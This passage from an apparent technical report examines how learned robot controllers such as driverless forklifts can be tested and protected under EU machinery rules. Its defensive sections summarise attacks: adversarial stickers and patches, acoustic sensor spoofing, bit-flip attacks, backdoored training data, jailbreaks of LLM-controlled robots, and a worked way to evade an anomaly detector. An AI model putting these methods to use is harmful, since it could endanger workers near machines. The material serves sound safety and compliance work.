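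In other cases, retraining fixes one failure, but the controller still fails under other conditions that its training left out. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately training a controller without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining fixed that weakness, a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The robot withstood pushes in both directions only after another round of retraining. The researchers knew what the training had left out, but a manufacturer usually does not.

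Vision models show a similar pattern. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model's success rate fell by less than two percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, but it fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports a gain of 23.5 points over a comparable model when the camera position changed, but only 0.1 points when the layout changed. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), six models completed at least 90% of the tasks under some changes and none under others.

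An average can hide changes in which tasks succeed. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares 80 pairs of simulated household tasks that were identical except for one difference. Under the strongest change in lighting, successes fell only from 59 to 57, but ten tasks went from success to failure and eight from failure to success. Some of these switches may be due to chance, since a small difference early in a run can change its outcome. A manufacturer that compared only the totals would still miss ten new failures, any of which might involve a person.

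Broader training therefore supports a claim that the controller can cope with the conditions engineers varied, and a weaker claim about similar conditions. It cannot supply the missing margin for conditions that nobody thought of. Training also cannot fix some of the remaining failures. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a model trained to work from many camera positions still failed, mainly when the target was at the edge of the picture, when the robot's own arm hid it, or when the arm could not reach far enough. A forklift with the same blind spots needs another sensor or a lower speed.

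## How can a learned controller be protected against deliberate interference?

Manufacturers have good methods for protecting a learned controller's software, weights and messages against attackers, but much weaker ones against someone who arranges what its cameras record. Deliberate interference is harder to withstand than natural disturbances because an attacker can choose a combination of errors that would almost never occur by chance, as the adversary did in Shi and colleagues' push tests.

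### What "malicious attempts" adds to the older duty

The 2006 directive already required control systems to withstand external influences, which can include attacks. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the European Trade Union Confederation argues that manufacturers have known about the hazards of remote access since that directive. The Machinery Regulation now names attacks expressly, which weakens the common argument that two independent sensors will rarely fail together. Manufacturers can often show this for accidental failures, but an attacker may be able to disable both sensors at once.

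Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, on "protection against corruption", adds more specific duties. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which compliance depends and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not.

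The Regulation does not define "reasonably foreseeable" attempts, but the December 2025 draft of EN 50742, the planned standard on corruption, gives partial guidance. In it, CENELEC states that nobody can predict the probability of an attempt, so a threat assessment must ignore the likelihood of being targeted. A forklift manufacturer therefore cannot argue that a warehouse truck is an unlikely target, but it can still consider how hard an attack would be and what harm it would cause.

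A manufacturer could ask whether anyone has demonstrated the attack on a comparable machine, whether the necessary equipment is on general sale, and whether an outsider could get close enough to use it. The manufacturer could hardly call an attack unforeseeable if researchers have published it and repeated it with cheap equipment. The duty probably doesn't cover an attack that requires the manufacturer's secret keys and a month alone with the truck, provided the manufacturer guards its keys.

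### False sensor signals

An attacker can disturb a sensor without touching the controller. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) played sound at 15 types of gyroscope, a chip that measures rotation. Seven resonated and gave false readings. They then tested two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

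That drone crashed without a neural network, so the weakness is not specific to learned controllers. Encryption would not have helped, because the reading was already wrong when the chip turned it into data. The main defences are physical, such as damping the sensor's housing, filtering its signal or adding a second sensor that works on a different principle.

### A misleading scene

An attacker can also change what is in front of the sensors without tampering with the sensors themselves. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A neural network classified it as a different sign, which the researchers had chosen in advance, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance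 cameras*, tested an attack closer to the forklift's problem and found that a printed picture held in front of the body often hid a person from a widely used detector.

Robots that act on camera images have the same weakness. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view, which reduced the success rate on simulated tasks by up to 100%.

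Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a detector simply multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight of size v and adds up the results. Some weights are positive and others negative. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

n × v × ε.

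If the pixels change by the same amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical change is only

√n × v × ε.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the deliberate change has almost 400 times the effect of the random one. For small changes, a real network behaves enough like a simple sum for this comparison to be useful. A manufacturer therefore learns little about attacks by testing a camera network with random noise.

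### Commands and networks

Someone with access to a machine's network may be able to interfere with it without misleading its sensors. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, examined a commercial robot arm. They found that an attacker on the network could alter its calibration and control settings, making it move inaccurately, and could change the status shown to the operator. A false status is particularly dangerous because a technician may approach an arm that the display wrongly shows as switched off.

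Radio links can be just as exposed. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw, which they called UniPwn, in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the G1 humanoid. The robots' Bluetooth set-up function relied on a secret key that was the same in every unit, and anyone nearby who knew it could take complete control. A compromised robot could then infect others within range. Within days, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

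The flaw had nothing to do with neural networks, and ordinary security practice would have prevented it. KAN Brief's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (2025), by authors from two German occupational safety institutes, describes similar weaknesses in industrial equipment, including radio controls that accept commands from any transmitter. One of the institutes analysed a range of machine control systems and found that in many cases an outsider could corrupt the emergency stop remotely "with surprising ease". The article gives no figures or product names, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

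Learned controllers that accept ordinary language have an additional weakness, because authentication identifies who sent a command but does not check whether the command is safe to carry out. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) used carefully worded requests to make three robot systems agree to harmful actions, often with a 100% success rate.

### Altered weights and poisoned training data

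Storing a network's weights as integers protects it much less against an attacker than against radiation, because radiation flips bits at random, which usually does little harm, while an attacker can choose which bits to flip. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched for the most damaging bits in an image classifier that stored its weights as 8-bit integers. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

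A plain checksum reveals accidental changes, but an attacker who can replace the weights can often calculate a new checksum and replace that too. A digital signature is harder to forge because creating one requires the manufacturer's private key. The truck stores only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

Poisoned training data passes even this check. An attacker might add images of people wearing a certain badge, labelled "empty aisle". The network would then work normally until somebody wore the badge. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a traffic-sign network with such a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor. After the network was retrained for another task, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of nearly 100% on robot models that performed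 almost normally without the trigger.

The manufacturer would sign the poisoned network in good faith, and its usual tests would not reveal the backdoor unless they included the trigger. The best protection is to record where each batch of data came from, limit who can change labels, and check samples by hand before training. A builder that starts from a downloaded model can do much less of this, because it rarely has the original data.

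### How EN 50742 works

CENELEC's draft begins with the ordinary risk assessment, which identifies the machine's hazards as if it had no protective measures. The reasoning is that an attack creates no new hazards but can disable the measures that control existing ones. For example, a forklift can already crush a person, so the question is whether an attacker could stop it from braking.

The manufacturer then lists everything the protective measures depend on, including interfaces, software and "critical data", meaning data whose manipulation can increase a hazard. A pedestrian detector's weights, its detection threshold and the camera's calibration all fit this definition.

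The next step is to determine the attack potential, which combines the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. The attack potential and the severity of the harm together determine a safety-related security level (SRSL) for each safety function. The table gives the main requirements in the December 2025 draft.

| Level | Attack potential | Software and critical data | Access and messages | Input data |
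|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | Completely isolated system | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| SRSL1 | Low | Integrity check at start-up | Authentication, authorised changes, message checks | Within set limits |
| SRSL2 | Moderate | Periodic checks as well, and proof of origin at installation | As for SRSL1 | Correct format, type and meaning |
| SRSL3 | Significant or critical, such as an internet connection | Cryptographic checks, signatures and secure boot | Unique identities, specific privileges, rejection of altered or replayed messages | Strict checks that take account of context |

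If the possible injury is reversible, the manufacturer may choose SRSL1 for a moderate attack potential and SRSL2 for a significant one. Under the draft, the designer first eliminates vulnerabilities, for example by removing an unnecessary port, then mitigates those that remain, and only then relies on instructions to the user.

Manufacturers can instead follow IEC 62443, an established series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Separate parts of the series cover the development process, whole systems and their components. Under this option, the draft requires security level 2 for identification, control of use, integrity and availability, and level 1 for restricting data flow and responding to events. These levels do not vary with the machine's exposure, so a manufacturer of an isolated machine may prefer the first option.

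The IEC 62443 option sets no confidentiality requirements, which is reasonable for most machines because reading a file does not endanger anyone. It is a weakness for a learned controller, since an attacker who has copied the weights can calculate which pattern will mislead the network. Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence, because a pattern designed for one network often works on another.

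### Has the standard been published and cited?

In April 2026, the European Commission listed October as the target for publishing EN 50742 and said that efforts were under way to cite it before January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported that the final draft was still with the national standards bodies for the last vote on 5 October. The text may still differ from the December draft. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported on 21 October that the Commission expected to publish its first list of standards under the Regulation before the end of the year.

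Most standards on that list will be older ones, and the Commission may limit the presumption of conformity where they do not cover new requirements. It has shown the expert group a possible example for a standard on two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics, where the restrictions would cover sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, among others. A manufacturer could follow such a standard in full and still have to prove separately that its control system withstands attacks.

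The European Commission confirmed that this gap can also make a notified body's involvement mandatory for products in Part B of Annex I. A supplier of camera systems that detect people could therefore no longer be able to declare conformity on its own, even if it had followed every older standard.

The delay that manufacturers' associations requested would have lasted until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, applies in full. According to IBF Solutions, the associations put the cost of compliance at more than one million euros for each platform architecture, and at five million for some manufacturers. These figures come from organisations that were campaigning for the delay, and they are harder to verify than the associations' complaint about uncertainty. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the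 Machinery Regulation* (2026) warns that manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies will interpret the requirements differently, and there is little to prevent this without a cited standard or a complete guide. DIN's *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery* (2025) is a draft standard on product cybersecurity with an annex linking it to the Regulation, so makers of wheel loaders may eventually have a more specific standard.

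### A remotely maintained forklift

Suppose the driverless forklift uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images and brake for them. The manufacturer's technicians can read error logs, change settings and install new weights over the mobile phone network. The braking function depends on the camera, its calibration, the weights, the detection threshold, the software and the link to the brakes.

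An attacker can reach the modem at any hour from anywhere in the world, so the exposure and the window of opportunity are large. A collision can cause permanent injury, so the reduction for reversible harm does not apply. The braking function therefore needs SRSL3.

Following the draft's order of priority, the manufacturer first asks whether remote technicians need to change the braking function at all. It could let them read logs remotely but have the truck accept new weights only when it is parked and somebody on site has turned a key. This prevents remote changes to the braking function while the truck is moving, and makes updates only slightly less convenient.

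Each technician then gets a personal account with limited rights, and the truck accepts only weights that carry the manufacturer's signature. Whenever the truck starts, secure boot checks the software's signature before any of the software runs. If the check fails, the truck stays parked or goes back to an earlier approved version of the software. While running, the truck periodically calculates a cryptographic hash of the weights, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with an authenticated reference value. It also keeps a record of every change to the safety software for five years.

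Security checks take time, and the draft requires that they do not impair safety. If the truck were moving at 2 m/s and took 50 milliseconds to authenticate a stop command, it would travel another 10 centimetres before it began to brake.

The signing key is also a risk, because anyone who stole it could sign a malicious update that every truck would accept. One such update could disable the brakes of 1,000 trucks in a single night. According to KAN Brief, wear is very unlikely to disable many machines at once, whereas an attack can affect every machine with the same control system. The performance levels in ISO 13849-1 do not account for such an attack, because they describe failures spread over time and place. The manufacturer should therefore keep the key offline, require two people to approve each signature, and update a few trucks before the rest.

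### When every signal is authentic

Suppose somebody sticks a printed pattern on a pallet, and the network fails to detect a worker standing beside it, so the truck does not brake. Every measure in the previous example has worked. The weights carry a valid signature, secure boot has run correctly, no outsider has accessed the network, and the camera has sent a genuine image of the scene.

The draft of EN 50742 does not seem to cover this case. CENELEC defines corruption as the accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data, and the pattern on the pallet does not modify any data. A manufacturer could try to apply the SRSL3 requirement for context-aware input validation, but a photograph of a patterned pallet satisfies all the constraints the draft lists there, which concern syntax, meaning, limits and protocols.

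Point (a) of section 1.2.1 has no such limit. The pattern is a maliciously placed external influence that leads to a hazardous situation, so the duty applies if the attempt was reasonably foreseeable. Following EN 50742 would probably give no presumption of conformity on this point, so the manufacturer would have to provide its own evidence. The delegated acts due by August 2028 may narrow this gap for high-risk AI. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, and Article 15 of that Act names such inputs.

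A pattern designed to mislead the controller may not deserve much attention in a warehouse with restricted access, because an intruder who can reach the pallets could also loosen a rack, which takes less skill. However, the pattern could arrive on the packaging of an ordinary delivery, without the attacker entering the building. The attack is more foreseeable for a delivery robot on a pavement, since any passer-by can put a sticker in its path.

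### Adversarial training and the defences that failed

Adversarial training made the four-legged robot in Shi and colleagues' experiment harder to topple, and it can also make a neural network that processes camera images more resistant to tampering. At each training step, a program searches for the small change to an image that causes the largest error, and the network then learns from the changed image.

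In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) compared an ordinary network with a hardened one on small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 256. Under attack, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 3.5%, and the hardened network's fell from 87.3% to 45.8%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports an improvement to about 74% accuracy under attack on the same kind of test.

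This is real progress, but a detector that failed in a quarter of attacks could not be a truck's only means of stopping. The figure also applies only to changes of the permitted size. A printed pattern changes a few parts of the image completely, so the manufacturer would also have to train against patterns, unusual clothing, projected light and anything else it considered foreseeable.

Many other defences looked better at first but later failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences recently presented at a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by obscuring the information that standard attacks use to find a damaging change. The researchers adapted their attacks and defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example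 Defenses*, defeated all 13 defences they examined, although the designers had tried to test them against attackers who adapted.

The attackers in these studies usually knew the defence and the network's weights, which a real intruder might not. The results still matter to assessors, because a manufacturer's test with a fixed set of attack images shows only that the network resists those images. A test is more useful if independent specialists get full details of the defence and time to design an attack against it.

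### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector stops the machine when an input differs from normal ones. This works well against crude interference, such as a covered camera or a position reading that jumps by three metres. It is less reliable against an attacker who knows what counts as normal. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images.

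The one-axis forklift shows how this can happen with a sensor reading. Without steering, its deviation grows by 10% per step, and bumps add up to 1 centimetre. The detector predicts each position reading from the previous reading and the steering command, and stops the truck if the prediction is wrong by more than 2 centimetres. Suppose a false offset s in the reading grows as

s′ = 1.1s + 1 cm.

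The offset follows the same law as the truck's own drift, so it adds only 1 centimetre to the prediction error and never triggers the detector. After 25 steps, or two and a half seconds, the offset is 10 × (1.1²⁵ − 1), or about 98 centimetres. The readings still show the truck within 4 centimetres of its line when it is about a metre away. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because bumps alone would then stop the truck repeatedly.

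### Cross-checking with a different sensor

A second sensor measuring the distance to the nearest rack would reveal the error long before the truck was a metre off course. Comparing two sensors' readings is therefore usually a stronger defence than examining one signal more closely, provided that the same trick does not mislead both.

This condition can fail in self-driving cars. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects whose shape misled networks that processed camera images and laser measurements together. The networks missed the objects in more than 90% of cases. In simulation, a car with industry-grade driving software hit them every time. Both sensors recorded the objects, but learned software interpreted both recordings, so the two channels shared a weakness.

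The forklift's manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the channels separate and letting either one stop the truck. If the second channel is a conventional laser scanner that reacts to anything within two metres, it does not need to recognise a person, so a printed pattern cannot make it mistake a leg for an empty aisle. However, an attacker can then stop the truck by disturbing only one channel. In most warehouses this is disruptive but not dangerous, provided the truck can stop safely where it is.

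## How much testing would show that a learned controller is resilient enough?

The boundary between performance levels c and d is one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone that a controller fails less often than this, a manufacturer has to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one machine working day and night. Manufacturers can reduce this time by using more trucks, simulation and algorithms that search for failures, but each adds assumptions that somebody has to check.

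### Where the three million hours come from

If a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for N hours without failing is

e^(−λN).

When λ is 3/N, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. A controller with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, so statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table applies the rule to the highest rate each performance level allows, assuming each forklift in the trial runs 5,000 hours a year.

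| Performance level | Highest rate per hour | Hours without a failure | Forklifts in a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 6 |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 60 |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 200 |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 600 |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6,000 |

A controller that only just meets its target has a 95% chance of failing at least once in such a test, and one ten times better than the target still has a 26% chance. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so reaching the same conclusion takes about 4.7 million hours.

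The manufacturer can save time by leaving out the hours in which nothing happens. If a person steps in front of the truck once every ten hours on average, three million hours contain 300,000 such encounters. Staging them at one a minute takes 5,000 hours. If the truck brakes every time, the same rule puts the probability of a miss below 1 in 100,000 per encounter, or fewer than one miss per million hours of normal operation. But 300,000 encounters with the same dummy in the same aisle would mostly repeat a single test.

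### What can invalidate the count

The rule assumes that the failure rate is constant, that somebody notices every failure, and that the test hours are independent and resemble later use. A new site can break the last assumption. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails only in low sun, at a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours of glare. In a warehouse with glare 1% of the time, the overall rate is one failure per million hours. For the same truck in a warehouse with large west-facing doors and glare 20% of the time, it is one per 50,000 hours.

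Independent test hours are also hard to get. Six hundred trucks in the same warehouse pass the same racks, lamps and workers. In the extreme case where repeated situations add no evidence, if every situation occurs 100 times, three million hours contain only 30,000 hours of new evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offers a way to make reliability claims that allow for such dependence between test runs.

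According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. An engineer who updates a conventional controller may be able to show that a change to the route display leaves the braking code untouched. Retraining a learned controller usually changes most of the network's weights, so it is much harder to show that earlier results still hold.

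Assessors can reduce the testing by taking other evidence into account. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from what the assessor already believes about the controller and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the design and from earlier products, that the failure rate is at most one in ten million hours. The worst case consistent with this belief puts the other 10% just above the target of one in a million. After N hours without a failure, the probability that the controller misses its target is then

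0.1e^(−N/10⁶) / (0.1e^(−N/10⁶) + 0.9e^(−N/10⁷)).

This falls to 5% after about 830,000 hours, just over a quarter of the original three million. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 3.3 million hours. The saving therefore comes entirely from the initial confidence, and there may be little experience with a new kind of network to justify starting at 90%.

The same approach can reuse some evidence after an update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites methods that use safe operation before a change to support claims about the changed software. These methods assume that the change was an improvement, which the manufacturer would have to justify separately for a retrained network.

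### Building the test space

Before testing, the manufacturer has to define the conditions in which the machine will work. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, describes two ways to do this. In the top-down method, engineers divide the intended surroundings into attributes such as lighting, weather and floor condition, then list the disturbances that follow from each. The bottom-up method uses failures and unusual readings from machines in use to add what that list left out. A manufacturer of a new product has little field data, so its first list depends mainly on the top-down method.

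The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of conditions. If the forklift's manufacturer lists eight conditions, including light, load, floor friction and tyre wear, and divides each into five levels, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. At two minutes per run, testing each combination once on a real truck would take a year and a half without a break.

A common compromise is to choose runs so that every pair of levels occurs together at least once, which takes only a few dozen runs. These runs find a failure caused by low sun and a heavy pallet together, but they can miss one that also requires a wet floor. Any three conditions have 125 combinations of levels, so a plan with 40 runs leaves at least 85 of them untested.

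Coverage is the share of the defined combinations that the tests include. At 100% coverage, the manufacturer has tested every combination on its list, but the list may be incomplete or its levels too broad. For example, "low sun" includes many angles, and the detector may fail at only one of them. Coverage also doesn't give a failure rate, because a test plan includes rare and common conditions equally often. To estimate a rate, the manufacturer must also know how often each condition occurs at its customers' sites.

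Some test tools also measure coverage inside the network, for example by recording which artificial neurons the tests have activated. This can help an engineer find inputs unlike those already tried. But a network can still misread a scene at dusk even if daylight tests have activated every neuron, so this measure cannot replace the list of operating conditions.

### Simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and field trials

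Simulation is the only practical way to test a controller for millions of hours before a truck goes on sale. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running ten times faster than real time, complete three million hours in 12.5 days. Simulators can also repeat a run exactly and test situations that would endanger real people.

Simulated tests are only as reliable as the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, one for each physical effect that the simulator reproduces badly. *Fail2Progress* (2025) sorts the gaps in its own robot experiments into perception, control, object shape, and physical contact. For example, real cameras are noisier than simulated ones, and real robots respond late and bend slightly. If a simulated forklift has perfect brakes and a clean camera lens, it could pass tests that it should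 fail.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the actual controller to a simulator, which supplies the sensor signals, receives the steering and braking commands, and calculates how the truck would move. A late command changes the next simulated image, so the test can reveal the effects of a slow processor or a faulty device driver, which an ordinary simulation may miss. The floors, brakes and people are still simulated. The test also runs in real time, so 20 rigs working day and night would need 17 years to complete three million hours.

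Field trials include real dirt, delays and human behaviour, but *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, notes that tests in physical surroundings are very difficult to automate and that developers can run only a limited number of scenarios. A manufacturer also cannot ask workers to step in front of an unproven truck, so it has to use dummies, which do not hesitate, slip or turn back as a person might.

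These methods work best together. The manufacturer can search widely in simulation, repeat the worst cases with the real controller, and then check a sample on a real truck.

### Algorithms that look for failures

Random simulation wastes most of its runs if failures are rare. The one-axis forklift illustrates how a search can do better. Its controller halves the sideways deviation at each step, and a bump then adds w, so that

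x′ = 0.5x + w.

The truck starts on its line and passes a rack post three steps later, with 5.25 centimetres of clearance on that side. The bumps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. At the post, the deviation is

x₃ = 0.25w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃,

and the truck hits the post if x₃ reaches 5.25. The probability of this is about 2.3 in a million, so random testing would need about 435,000 runs on average to produce one collision. A truck that passed 100 such posts an hour would hit one about every 4,350 hours. With a neural network in place of the written rule, nobody could calculate this probability by hand, but the search methods would still work because they only need the results of simulated runs.

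**Falsification** turns the safety requirement into a number and searches for disturbances that make it as small as possible. Here that number is the margin 5.25 − x₃, and a negative value means a collision. Suppose the algorithm starts with bumps of 1, −1 and 2 centimetres, which leave a margin of 3.5. It raises the third bump to 4, and the margin falls to 1.5. It then raises the second bump to 3, and the margin falls to −0.5, so the third run ends in a collision.

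For more complicated requirements, engineers often use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals change over time. An example is "the truck must always stop within two seconds of a person entering its path." *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that the algorithm calculates how strongly each simulated run satisfies the statement and stops when this value becomes negative. The survey also describes FalsifyAI, a tool for neural network controllers that alternates between exploring new behaviour and refining the most promising disturbances.

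Falsification shows that a failure is possible but does not measure how likely it is. If the limits on the bumps are wide enough, it might find a collision that would happen only in an earthquake.

**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the likeliest path to a failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as choosing disturbances to

maximise P(path), subject to the path ending in a failure.

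In the example, the most likely collision is the one with the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² + w₃². Its bumps are 1, 2 and 4 centimetres, which bring the truck exactly to the post. This path is about 12 times as likely as the one that falsification found. It also shows the engineer that the last bump matters most, because the controller has no time to correct it.

In a realistic simulator, a reinforcement learning program finds a likely sequence of disturbances that makes the controller fail. It learns by trial and error, earning reward for failures and losing reward for unlikely disturbances. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype system that prevents aircraft collisions. An extension looks for failures that occur in one version of a system but not in another, which would suit a manufacturer that has just retrained its network.

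The method also has a weakness that affects safety assessments. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tends to find accidents no controller could avoid, such as a pedestrian jumping in front of a car at the last moment, and to find the same type of accident repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

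**Importance sampling** estimates how often failures occur. The simulator deliberately makes dangerous disturbances common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. In the example, the engineer draws the three bumps from normal distributions centred on 1, 2 and 4 centimetres instead of zero. About half of the runs now end in a collision. The weight of each collision is its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one, which works out as

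e^(10.5 − 4x₃).

A collision in which the truck barely touches the post counts as about 1/36,000 of a collision, and one in which it goes a centimetre further counts as about 1/2,000,000. The estimated collision probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the estimate takes about 520 runs, compared with about 44 million in random testing.

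This saving depends on the engineer modelling the bumps correctly and accounting for every likely way to collide. If the real bumps are 20% larger than in the model, the true probability of a collision is 29 times the estimate. If there is a second post at the same distance on the other side, the altered distribution will almost never produce a collision with it, so the estimate will be half the true value. The standard error can be low despite either mistake.

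ISO/IEC describes a related method called multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The simulator first estimates how often the truck comes within, say, 4 centimetres of the post, then continues from those runs to estimate how often it comes closer. Six stages with a probability of 11.5% each give the same 2.3 in a million. The engineer does not have to know in advance which bumps are dangerous, but still needs to know how often bumps of each size occur.

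### Do these searches beat random testing?

Guided searches usually find more failures in the same number of runs, though the advantage varies greatly. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small wheeled robot whose neural network turns camera images into driving commands. Their program placed circles of noise on the images, concentrating on the parts that most influenced the network, and searched for small patterns that changed the steering a lot. Its median success rate was 70%, against 53.85% for an unguided search.

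They also measured the effect of each part of the method. Searching for a pattern that worked on several representative images instead of one raised the median success rate from 50% to 57.5%, and guiding the search towards influential parts of the image raised it to 70%. The gain was smaller than in the rack-post example, probably because failures were common. A search can't improve much on a method that already succeeds more than half the time. When failures are rare, the difference can be much larger, as it was in Shi and colleagues' push tests.

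Testing methods can be compared fairly only if each gets the same resources. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares random testing against five fuzzers, programs that repeatedly alter earlier test inputs and keep the promising ones. Each method ran on the same hardware for the same time. The paper compares the diversity of the failures as well as their number, because a hundred collisions with the same post may all have one cause. Independent checks of such tools are scarce. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first replicability study of tests for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

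A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses requirements selected so that a standard search would find a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts, which means the search missed an existing failure in the other 10% to 45%. Such a search can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the margin larger although a collision exists elsewhere. Repeating the search from different starting points helps. If each search misses a failure 45% of the time, five independent searches all miss it only about 2% of the time. But the manufacturer does not know the miss rate for a failure it has never seen.

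### How well do simulated failures predict real ones?

Failures in simulation often occur on the real machine too, but simulation also misses many real failures. Sohail and colleagues repeated a sample of their tests on the physical robot. The robot failed in 95% of the tests where the simulation had predicted failure, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the robot's failures. Simulated and real failure times were moderately correlated (0.617).

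For every 100 failures in simulation, these figures imply about 142 on the real robot, including 47 that the simulation did not predict. A manufacturer can therefore take simulated failures seriously without checking every one, but a simulation run without failures is much weaker evidence of how the real machine will behave. The figures come from one robot and one kind of disturbance, so they would probably differ for a forklift in low sun.

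Engineers who work with industrial robots are more confident in simulation. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes trials of Surrealist, a tool that searches for difficult obstacle arrangements. Half of the participants found its scenarios more challenging than their usual manual tests, and they said the failures matched those of real robots. On a scale where 5 meant no concern about the difference between simulation and reality, their average answer was 4.5. They still mentioned sensor noise, moving objects and unrealistically simple obstacles as weaknesses, and one would have repeated the tests on a real robot.

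These opinions are about navigation around obstacles, which depends less on the details of camera images than pedestrian detection does. The people who gave them can also compare simulated failures only with the real failures they already know about. Sohail and colleagues' measurements are better evidence of what a simulation misses.

A manufacturer also has to define failure carefully. In the Surrealist trials, a run counted as a failure if a safety layer stopped the robot before a predicted collision. Under point (a) of section 1.2.1, such a stop would normally count as withstanding the stress, if stopping there was safe. A manufacturer that used the trials' definition would overestimate its dangerous failures, but if it counted every stop as a success, it could overlook a truck that keeps blocking an escape route.

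### What the robustness standards require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and CEN-CENELEC (2023) adopted it as a European technical report. The second part (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The third part, still a draft, covers statistical methods and is the most relevant to testing.

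Under this draft, the developer must define the intended domain of use and the disturbances the network should withstand. Before the assessment, it must also set and justify the pass thresholds. It must test the network against each disturbance separately where possible, and also against meaningful combinations. The test data should be as independent of the training data as practicable. If the developer moves the network to a chip with different arithmetic, it should check that the network still meets the thresholds. Once the network is in use, the developer must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment, and must do so more often for riskier uses. A network that keeps learning must pass on both the old and the new data.

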